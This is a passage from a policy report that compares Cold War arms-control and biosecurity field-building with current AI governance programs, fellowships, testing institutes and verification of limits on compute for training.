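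| Biosecurity | Sloan, Defense Department, Open Philanthropy | Research, meetings, a part-time fellowship | Sloan 2000–10; fellowship since 2012 | Over 330 former fellows | The 2004 advisory board; DNA-screening guidance | New funders took over |
| Nuclear expertise since the Cold War | The government, MacArthur, Hewlett, Carnegie | Government offices, core support, projects | Shrinking since the 1990s | A net loss | New START's approval in 2010 | Probably four of MacArthur's ten core grantees found some new money |

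### What made expertise last

The Harvard, Stanford and Cornell centers are all still open almost fifty years after Ford endowed them. Harvard's Belfer Center still edits *International Security*, and its website on Russia drew 717,000 page views in 2025, according to the center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities*. But an endowment does more to keep a center open than to keep it focused on its original subject. The center's *Our Impact* lists among its former fellows a deputy prime minister of Canada and the head of Iceland's energy authority, whose jobs have little to do with arms control.

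Endowments are also expensive. If Sloan had put its $44.1 million into an endowment for biosecurity, a 5 percent payout would have provided about $2.2 million a year, less than half of what the Center for Health Security alone was spending before its large grant in 2017. Sloan instead spent about $4.4 million a year, and was spending at that rate when the anthrax letters arrived. At 5 percent, an endowment takes twenty years to pay out as much as the donor put in, so a donor who expects the important decisions to come sooner will usually get more from ordinary grants.

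Permanent posts need the university's cooperation as well as the donor's money. Before MacArthur started its science and security program, many of the people it consulted recommended "institution building", Physics Today reported. The foundation followed the advice but got few new professorships.

Steady government demand did more for seismology than any endowment could have. Budgets fluctuated, but the Air Force always needed seismologists because it had to monitor foreign tests with or without a treaty. According to the Seismological Society of America, the Pentagon transferred responsibility for applied seismology in 1994 to the Energy Department, whose laboratories could hire the people it trained. Even so, a National Academies panel found in 1997 that the two departments were spending much too little, $12 million a year, on the research it considered urgent.

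People also stayed in a field when someone besides the original patron would employ them. Seismologists could study earthquakes, and biosecurity specialists could work for hospitals and health departments. Treaty negotiators had only the State Department and a few think tanks, which probably explains why the nuclear policy groups suffered so much when MacArthur left the field. MacArthur closed four large programs within a few years, and Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that, according to grantees, the nuclear field faced the most acute problems.

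### What made it influential

When experts clearly influenced a decision, they had usually finished the analysis before officials needed it, as Vela's researchers and Ashton Carter had. Finished analysis can also go unused. By 2020 the MacArthur Foundation's grantees had produced what the foundation called a "deep reservoir of credible solutions", but the Trump administration gave outside groups few chances to use them.

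Whether nuclear policy groups can time their work to government decisions depends partly on how they are funded. The consultants who later evaluated MacArthur's program first studied Hewlett's, in ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). They heard that nuclear policy groups used to publish reports whether or not anyone in government was considering the subject. Hewlett gave general operating grants, which were rare in the field, and grantees said these let them change subjects when an opportunity appeared. One group used its grant to hire a half-time communications officer, who then recruited other organisations to the New START campaign.

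Personal trust decided whom officials listened to. Senators heard the arguments before the 1991 vote because Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who trusted David Hamburg, had arranged a briefing. Yevgeny Velikhov similarly got American scientists a hearing in Moscow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), which Nunn co-founded, gives a more flattering explanation for the 1991 vote, saying that senators who disliked the politics "were won over on the substance." Some surely were, once they had heard it at the briefing.

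Alumni in office were more useful for carrying out a policy than for getting a government to adopt it. Carter and William Perry took over Nunn-Lugar after Congress had passed it. Jane Wales, who had run the Carnegie program that paid for Carter's research, later became a senior director at the National Security Council, according to the Department of Defense. President Biden's national security adviser and his under secretary for arms control were both Belfer Center alumni, but they could not restart New START's inspections without Moscow's cooperation.

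Partners on the other side were therefore essential for treaties but less important for American laws, because a domestic agency can adopt a committee's proposal without a rival's agreement. The health department did this when it set up the biosecurity advisory board.

### Durable without influence, and the reverse

China's arms control specialists have worked for more than thirty years, but there is no sign that they have slowed the growth of China's arsenal. Cornell's program has lasted even longer, but a boycott by its physicists did not stop research on President Reagan's missile shield.

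By contrast, the Harvard study of Soviet warheads took only a year or two, and the Natural Resources Defense Council's seismometers had been in Kazakhstan for only weeks when they helped sway the House.

Both projects depended on people whom someone else had been paying for years, so they don't show that a funder should pay for short projects and skip the centers. Carter had a job at an endowed center. The seismologists who flew to Kazakhstan worked at universities, in a field that Vela had greatly enlarged, and the council could recruit them within weeks because they already knew how to do the work. A short project in a field with no such people would have to train them first.

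Some ways of making expertise last also reduce its influence. Government contracts kept the Center for Health Security going but, in Open Philanthropy's judgement, made it somewhat less candid. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators thought the nuclear field, whose leaders rarely changed, had accumulated vast knowledge but had never built public support for its aims.

### Choices the cases leave open

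Ford gave two-thirds of its first appropriation to Harvard, while MacArthur began by spreading its money over hundreds of recipients. Neither approach clearly did better, and they are hard to compare because MacArthur also made some large grants, such as its last one to Brookings, and Hewlett mixed the two. Hewlett made 128 grants, but five organisations received 53 percent of the $24.7 million, an average of about $2.6 million each. ORS Impact credits two of the five with the New START campaign and a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors. These were already among the strongest organisations in the field, so their success may owe little to the size of the grants.

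The cases also don't show whether experts need to agree with one another. The Cambridge group of the 1960s shared a theory of stability, which helped its members give consistent testimony against missile defense. By 1977 the field was divided, according to the Stanford University report to Ford. Some people thought weapons were evil in themselves and grudgingly accepted limits as a step towards disarmament. Others saw arms control as a trial run for world law and eventually world government. Biosecurity specialists disagreed about how likely an attack was but still got hospitals to prepare. Agreement may help most when there is a single decision to win, as there was over missile defense in 1969. But the Cambridge group was also smaller than its successors and had better access to the White House, and either could explain its success.

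The cases also can't show whether government money is better than private money, because governments and foundations mostly bought different things. Only a government could have paid for Vela, and no American agency would have put seismometers in Kazakhstan while President Reagan was refusing to stop testing. Both kinds of funder also left suddenly. Other foundations told ORS Impact that they felt blindsided by Hewlett's departure after years of planning together. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the Emerging Leaders fellowship, which kept much the same format when it passed from the Defense Department to Open Philanthropy, but nobody seems to have compared the classes each funded.

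### Evidence from other fields

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked at how other young fields grew. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centers, and that these often worked.

Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. Foundations and other early funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, much of it on two new institutes. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Hardly any textbooks on medical ethics existed, so teachers used one by two bioethicists that, like Carter's study, was ready when the demand came.

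Muehlhauser also quotes Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, who says European doctors faced the same new technologies as American doctors, but their professional societies kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists had much less say there. If Baker is right, American bioethicists gained influence largely because American doctors had neglected the subject. Muehlhauser thinks the funders "got lucky" in how much their early grants changed.

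In geriatrics, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a lasting reason to teach the subject. Few arms control funders found a similar way to keep schools teaching their subject.

Funders of the conservative legal movement corrected their own mistakes. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation arguing that conservative public-interest law firms were too close to local business and too far from Washington and the universities. Several foundations moved their money as a result. MacArthur also commissioned a frank evaluation, but its board then decided to leave nuclear security. Steven Teles, whose history of the conservative legal movement Muehlhauser relies on, thinks the movement's donors did well to trust people they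 knew and to accept goals that were hard to measure. Ford had chosen its centers similarly, but it had no comparable critic to point out what was going wrong.

Muehlhauser's study is good evidence that the usual methods can build a field, including in subjects far from weapons. It is not evidence of how often they do, because he chose cases that resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016 and had good histories available, and historians seldom write about a field that never got started. He did include two fields that stalled, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, and suggested that their advocates had sought popular attention before doing much science and had antagonised neighbouring scientists. But both fields also rest on doubtful technical claims, which might explain their slow growth even if their strategy was sound. He spent less than ten hours on the history of the legal movement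 and repeatedly warned that his impressions might be wrong. His employer was also about to spend money on these methods.

A better study would follow every field-building program that foundations started in, say, the 1970s, including those that left nothing behind. Records of failed programs may be hard to find, but foundations list their grants in annual reports, so it should at least be possible to compile the list of programs.

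### How far to trust the record

Much of the history comes from people with a stake in it. The Carnegie Corporation (2012) describes its own grants as "Laying the Groundwork for Nunn-Lugar", and Sloan paid a grantee to write the history of its biosecurity program. Outside evaluators also rely on such people. Of the 35 people ORS Impact interviewed about Hewlett's program, 26 were grantees, other funders, or Hewlett's own staff and advisers. Program officers had judged that more than 80 percent of the grants met their targets. The evaluators doubted that grantees had reported candidly, since admitting failure could jeopardize their next grant. They also chose not to judge the program by its policy victories.

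None of the programs had a comparison group, and the aid plan that failed in November 1991 is only a rough substitute for one. The most reliable evidence of influence is therefore written, such as the wording the Senate took from the Harvard study. Such evidence exists only when experts affect a text, so it misses most of what training and long-standing relationships might achieve. Soskis found many sources that mentioned Carnegie's and MacArthur's decade of grants before 1991, but none detailed enough to show how the money had shaped the field.

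The record can also understate what a funder did. Hewlett kept a low profile, and many of the people ORS Impact interviewed did not know that Hewlett's grants had enabled the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate the New START campaign.

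## What AI governance has borrowed from these programs

AI governance now has a counterpart to most of the older arms control and biosecurity programs. Some of the founders had nuclear history in mind, while in other cases only an observer would notice the similarity. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start a center on AI and national security. In today's money, that is nearly twice what the Ford Foundation spent on its first round of arms control centers. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had already written case studies of young fields for Open Philanthropy.

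### Two research centers

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes analysis for national security policymakers. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organization. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing pressure to act on AI and wanted them to have good advice when they acted. Like Ford's centers, CSET was meant to train staff and students for policy jobs.

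Open Philanthropy explained the grant partly in the language of nuclear strategy. It thought officials often confused technological superiority with security, and the dangers it listed included arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes. One founding fellow, Michael Sulmeyer, had worked on arms control at the Pentagon. But the foundation named no nuclear or biosecurity program as its model, so the comparison to Ford's centers is an outside interpretation.

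The foundation also worried that it might be too early to give useful advice on AI and that the center might provoke premature regulation. Matheny, the center's founder, was so important to the plan that the foundation would reconsider if he left. He left for the White House in early 2021, but Open Philanthropy continued its support, adding $42 million that August. This brought the center's funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, according to CSET. By then the center had over 50 full-time staff.

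CSET plausibly influenced US policy on computer chips. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its paper on why AI chips matter came out a year before chip shortages became front-page news. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the paper, later joined the staff of the National Security Council, and in October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Ben Buchanan, another founding fellow, became the White House's special adviser on AI. As with Ashton Carter and the Soviet warheads, the analysis was ready early and one of its authors then moved into government. Unlike in Carter's case, nobody has matched the wording of the chip rules to CSET's paper.

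CSET has no endowment like Harvard's or Stanford's. At a 5 percent payout, a $100 million endowment would have provided $5 million a year indefinitely, perhaps a third of what CSET was able to spend. CSET's grants were due to run out in 2025. Its donors that year included Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million, and the Hewlett and Smith Richardson foundations. Open Philanthropy is not on the donor list, though the list may leave out money promised in earlier years. NVIDIA, which makes many of the chips that CSET studies, gave less than $15,000.

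Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has cited the nuclear precedent, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Yale in 2016. It later moved to Oxford and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Dafoe's 2020 essay *AI Governance* distinguished two ways to value research. Under the "product model", a funder pays for written answers to particular questions. Under the "field building model", the funder mostly pays for what researchers gain along the way, such as competence, reputation and contacts, and for the chance to find and train junior people. Dafoe guessed that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research was of the second kind.

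Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But when governments negotiated, much depended on details no one could have planned for decades ahead, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personality of Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan. Dafoe concluded that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail. Governments would instead need experts in many subjects who could adapt quickly and whom powerful people already trusted.

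The 1991 vote on Soviet warheads supports Dafoe's point about trust, but it also suggests that he undervalued written work. Senator Nunn's aides needed a finished study as well as a physicist they trusted. The 1945 example also fits his argument poorly, because the negotiations failed even though the Americans had superb experts, including Robert Oppenheimer.

GovAI has put the field-building model into practice. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in London and Washington that year, and that its research staff grew from 11 to 17. Three months is much less than the year or two that Ford's fellows spent at Harvard. It is long enough for a fellow to finish a paper and for GovAI to judge the fellow's ability, but hardly long enough to learn a second discipline. GovAI relies partly on core support, including $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy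 in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025).

Former fellows have gone to the US Senate, Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as destinations, and Dafoe later joined DeepMind. Some arms controllers also worked in weapons laboratories, but those laboratories belonged to the government that would sign the treaties.

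### Fellowships in Washington

The Horizon fellowship resembles the Scoville fellowship, but it pays more and reaches further into government. Horizon places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for 2027. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, then spend two months finding a host with Horizon's help, and usually start work in the summer. Junior fellows get six months at a think tank on a salary of $78,000. More experienced fellows get a year, which may be renewable, on a salary of $130,000. The host organisation directs their work, but Horizon pays them.

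The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and January 2026 and was preparing another 35 for 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Scoville would need about six years to place 35 people. Horizon also runs a part-time program with career grants of up to $100,000 for people who want to move into AI policy. Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including some at the State Department and the Pentagon.

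TechCongress sends technologists only to Congress. Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded it to persuade Congress to invest in its own technical staff. It has placed nearly 140 people since 2015. Georgetown McCourt School's *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders* gives 146, which may include people placed through a one-time program in 2020. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 fellows for 2026, nine of whom work on AI in offices of both parties.

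The one-time program produced the clearest result. During the pandemic, TechCongress sent a group of fellows to help Congress with its own digital services, and Congress then created a permanent House Digital Service. According to TechCongress, other fellows helped organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, and helped draft a House report on technology monopolies. The committees would probably have held the hearing and written the report without them.

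TechCongress says that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. It takes no money from companies and no more than 20 percent of its budget from any one funder. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of Horizon, CSET and GovAI, so those three are much more vulnerable to one foundation withdrawing its support, as nuclear groups were when MacArthur left their field.

Both programs look more like the fellowships that have placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. Neither describes itself as a copy of a nuclear or biosecurity fellowship.

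The figures of 90 percent and two-thirds include fellows who would have gone into government anyway. Nuclear fellowships lack a near-miss comparison, but *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes something close to one for other programs. It follows 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public service fellowships, including one for child welfare and the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows, and compares how the two groups' careers changed after they applied. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but had not received a fellowship or a placement.

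In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap narrowed over time but remained eight years after the fellowship began. Many finalists went into universities or consulting, but 57 percent of all finalists worked in government at some point. A fellowship that reports 90 percent of its alumni in public service may therefore have led only about a third of them into it.

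On that estimate, Horizon would still be good value. A year's fellowship costs about $150,000 in salary, benefits and training. If the program put 30 more of every 100 fellows into government, each additional official would cost about $500,000, less than half as much as an added specialist in the earlier nuclear example. But some of the four programs let agencies hire fellows directly when the fellowship ended. If Horizon's fellows have to apply for their next jobs like anyone else, its effect may well be smaller.

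Horizon could find out if it has kept the names of the finalists it turned down and can trace them. It already has enough fellows to detect an effect of 30 points.

### Testing models and checking agreements

The nearest counterparts to the Pentagon's seismology program are the AI institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Both test advanced models, partly to find out whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The British institute grew out of a task force with £100 million of initial funding, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Nuclear history had little influence on their creation. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute, he also proposed an international panel of AI scientists, modeled on the United Nations' climate panel.

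Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute also helps train newcomers. In summer 2026 it was among the organisations that proposed projects for GovAI's fellows, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

These institutes mostly test models that companies choose to show them, but a treaty between rivals would need a way to check on a party with something to hide. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, explicitly take nuclear verification as their model. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked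 alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no such measurement. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

A limit on training would be easier to check than a limit on behavior, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a method that works roughly as follows:

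1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights.
3. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at intermediate stages.
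4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints. For each one, the developer must produce a training record that accounts for it.
5. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the recorded training on computers that both sides trust. If the stated data and settings do not turn one intermediate copy into the next, the record is false.
6. From records that pass, the inspectors work out how much computing each run used and compare it with the agreed limit.

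Choosing chips at random keeps the number of inspections small. If a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run, each chip inspected has a 99 percent chance of not being one of them. The chance that 300 inspected chips all miss the run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Inspecting 300 chips would therefore catch the run 95 percent of the time, as long as every chip involved held a revealing fingerprint. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the same inspection would catch it just 26 percent of the time. The experts at Geneva in 1958 faced the same kind of trade-off when they debated the number of stations.

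The method could fail if a government obtained untracked chips or tampered with the software on chips it had declared. Developers would also resist handing over records full of trade secrets. Solving these problems would take chip designers, cryptographers and customs investigators, and a nuclear inspector's training covers hardly any of the skills needed. Even then, the method would measure only how much computing went into a model, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous the model is.

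### Talks between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest counterpart to Pugwash. Western and Chinese computer scientists first met under that name in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they said in a joint statement that cooperation between scientists and governments during the Cold War had helped avert nuclear catastrophe. They also proposed limits that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to make weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

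The group publishes its conclusions, whereas Pugwash hoped that participants would pass on theirs privately. A published statement lets outsiders see what Chinese and Western scientists can agree on. It does not show that any official acted on it, and no government decision can be confidently traced to these meetings.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on one point that experts had been discussing. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua had been holding unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so the Americans did not need persuading. Any influence the talks had was on the Chinese side, where it is hardest to observe.

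### Nuclear experts in AI policy

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has made the most direct argument from nuclear history. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and in places prevented it, which he treats as evidence against the common belief that an arms race in military AI is inevitable. He also argues from this history that small, well-organised communities of experts can start arms control even among states that are building up their weapons, contrary to the belief that states will ignore any call for limits that conflicts with their interests.

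The second claim depends on the history behind it, and Cameron and Kuklick doubt that experts made governments want the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s. The record better supports a narrower version of Maas's claim, in which leaders want an agreement for their own reasons and a prepared group of experts helps decide what it limits and how to verify compliance. That is still a good reason to train such a group before leaders want an agreement.

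Jones (2025) argues in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, that nuclear specialists should work on AI governance because they understand escalation and know how rivals build shared rules. He suggests that they help AI companies improve their voluntary safety policies, which cover the risk that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and invite company staff to unofficial talks between states. He grants that AI companies are mostly private, that no reliable verification tools exist and that AI is harder to contain, but he thinks these differences from the nuclear field are a reason for nuclear experts to lead. His argument seems right for diplomacy but less convincing for verification, where nuclear specialists' knowledge of physics has little use.

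A few have made the move. GovAI's new research scholars include Rebecca Hersman, who once directed the Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS.

The largest organised effort teaches nuclear specialists about AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* describes the two-year grant behind it, made because most nuclear experts in universities and nonprofits could not judge how AI would affect deterrence and arms control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) puts the grant at $400,000. Accelerator members typically have at least seven to ten years' experience in the nuclear field and keep their jobs, as Emerging Leaders fellows do. They spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area seeing how people build and test AI systems, then attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups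 on problems such as early warning and verification.

More than 100 people applied for the 26 places in the first class (Institute for Security and Technology, *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*, 2026). Fourteen members work for American government departments or the armed forces, including four on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, and others come from the weapons laboratories, NATO and the United Nations. If the second class is about as large, the grant comes to less than $8,000 per member, about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy paid for each Emerging Leaders place. Applications for the second class are open until 8 January 2027 (Institute for Security and Technology, *Call for Applications*, 2026).

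The members should become better judges of AI in early-warning systems and nuclear command, where most of them have influence. Few are likely to write rules for AI companies or design checks on training runs, because the program chose people for their closeness to nuclear decisions and expects them to keep making those decisions.

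## Where the precedents do not fit AI

The nuclear comparison is popular well beyond these programs. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was losing control of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Many people who have studied the comparison find it misleading. They usually object to copying the treaties or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and seldom discuss how the nuclear field trained its experts. But at least six differences between AI and the older fields also affect training.

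### Who holds the knowledge

Governments built the bomb, and the people who understood it worked for governments or their contractors, but companies build the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built. Anyone hiring experts away from these companies has to compete with their pay.

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the cost at $107,000 a month for each employee. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much on its staff in two and a half days as private funders gave to all nuclear policy work in a year before MacArthur left. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) cites. Fellowships and governments pay far less:

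| Position | Pay or cost per year |
|---|---|
| Scoville fellow | About $50,000 |
| RAND postdoctoral fellow | $110,000 |
| Experienced Horizon fellow | $130,000 |
| Top of the main federal pay scale | Just under $200,000 |
| Best-paid open posts at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Up to $503,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee | About $1.3 million |
| Average OpenAI stock award, without salary | $1.5 million |

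The company averages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a few very large awards probably pull them up and stock can lose its value. Still, an engineer who leaves one of these companies for a year in a Senate office gives up most of their income.

METR's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise enough money but could not find enough people. It had 35 staff at the time, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. If Barnes is right, better-paid fellowships would mostly move researchers from one safety organisation to another, and only training would add to the supply. But training needs teachers, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the companies are drawing professors as well as students away from universities, so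 society may lose the expertise to govern what the companies build. Ford's centers never faced this problem on such a scale, because few employers competed for professors of physics and political science.

Outsiders cannot match the companies' pay, so some appeal to conscience. In an open letter of 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, urging those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He acknowledged that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public.

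Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs, which tries to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That would pay for about 400 years of one person's work at METR's top salary, but only about 155 at Anthropic's average cost per employee. LawZero may have many potential recruits, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July warning that AI might be developing faster than humans could control. Most of them seem to have stayed at their companies so far.

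Outsiders became competent in nuclear matters even though nuclear knowledge was secret, which is the best reply to the worry that knowledge about AI is held inside companies. University seismologists never saw the constants in the Air Force's formula, but they showed that the official estimates of the size of Soviet tests were too high. AI is easier to study in one respect. Anyone can download many models just one generation behind the best, as Klyman and Piliero note, while a physicist in 1980 could not obtain a warhead from the previous year.

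But outsiders still cannot see what happens inside the companies. This fall Anthropic gave METR unusually close access to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. Readers must therefore take METR's word for much of its reasoning, as Congress had to take the Air Force's word on Soviet tests.

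The seismologists could appeal to a government that held the data and could have released it, but people outside the AI companies would need a law requiring the companies to give them access. Washington's dealings with the companies are also hard to follow. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of a new federal process for advanced models are confidential.

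### How fast the knowledge ages

A fellow who learns what today's models can do may find the knowledge out of date before the fellowship ends. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, by the time a fellow who starts a one-year program today finishes it, the best models will have time horizons of nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

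Even specialists struggle to keep up with AI progress. A METR researcher published forecasts for all of 2026 on 14 January, and about a month later thought the software engineering ones were already much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Measurements of AI time horizons have weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This mostly affects the early part of the trend, because leading models passed 30 minutes by early 2025. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent,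 so horizons would still grow eightfold to thirteenfold a year, but the horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates that extend METR's trend were 33 times as long as the tasks AI was completing in actual use inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He also found that the length of those tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predict. A tenfold rise on METR's tasks may therefore mean much less than a tenfold change in what AI can do in an office. But even threefold growth a year would soon make a book about what models can do out of date.

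Some of what a fellow learns would stay useful. A fellow who spends a year in a Senate office learns how a committee drafts a bill and which officials must agree to it, and most of that will still be true in ten years. Methods of measurement also last longer than the measurements. The methods seismologists developed in the 1960s to tell explosions from earthquakes work just as well today.

AI may also be slower to replace expert judgment than routine technical work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, which doesn't include advising a minister. But past forecasts have aged badly,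 so a funder shouldn't count on this gap lasting a whole career.

Program length matters more in AI than it did in arms control. The time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, nearly doubles during GovAI's three-month fellowship. It roughly triples between January, when Horizon's fellows start training, and summer, when they usually start work. Horizon can teach fellows about Congress before they start work, but it would do better to teach them about current models afterward, and to keep teaching them.

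### Nothing agreed to count

New START's inspectors counted warheads, and inspectors of civil nuclear power have a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use to monitor, because a country can run reactors without making bomb-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such line, since the same system could help scientists design a drug or help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

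The guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most forceful case against nuclear-style controls. It compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Advanced chips come close, but smugglers have taken many of them to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it. If inspectors would have nothing to count, governments have no reason to employ them, and a training program would prepare people for jobs that do not exist.

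Several writers reply that computing also depends on physical resources. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson note that computation takes space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble those on some nuclear equipment. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the computing power needed to build advanced models, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track the chips used in training much as they track weapons-grade material. A later AI Frontiers article instead proposes giving auditors wide access to the major companies, which would need no new technology.

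Arms controllers also sometimes limited a proxy for what they cared about. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on computing would have the same weakness, because developers could train better models with the same number of chips. But the launcher limits gave many verification specialists years of work, and a computing limit could do the same.

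No government has agreed to such a limit, so AI verifiers lack the steady customer that seismologists had in the Air Force. People who test models are better off, since government bodies, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help, according to 金融界. A young specialist can therefore make a career of testing AI now and could learn to verify compliance with a treaty later, as the Vela group's seismologists moved from studying bombs to studying earthquakes. But the skills overlap less in AI, because an evaluator studies what a model can do, while a treaty inspector would need to find hidden chips.

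### No common doctrine

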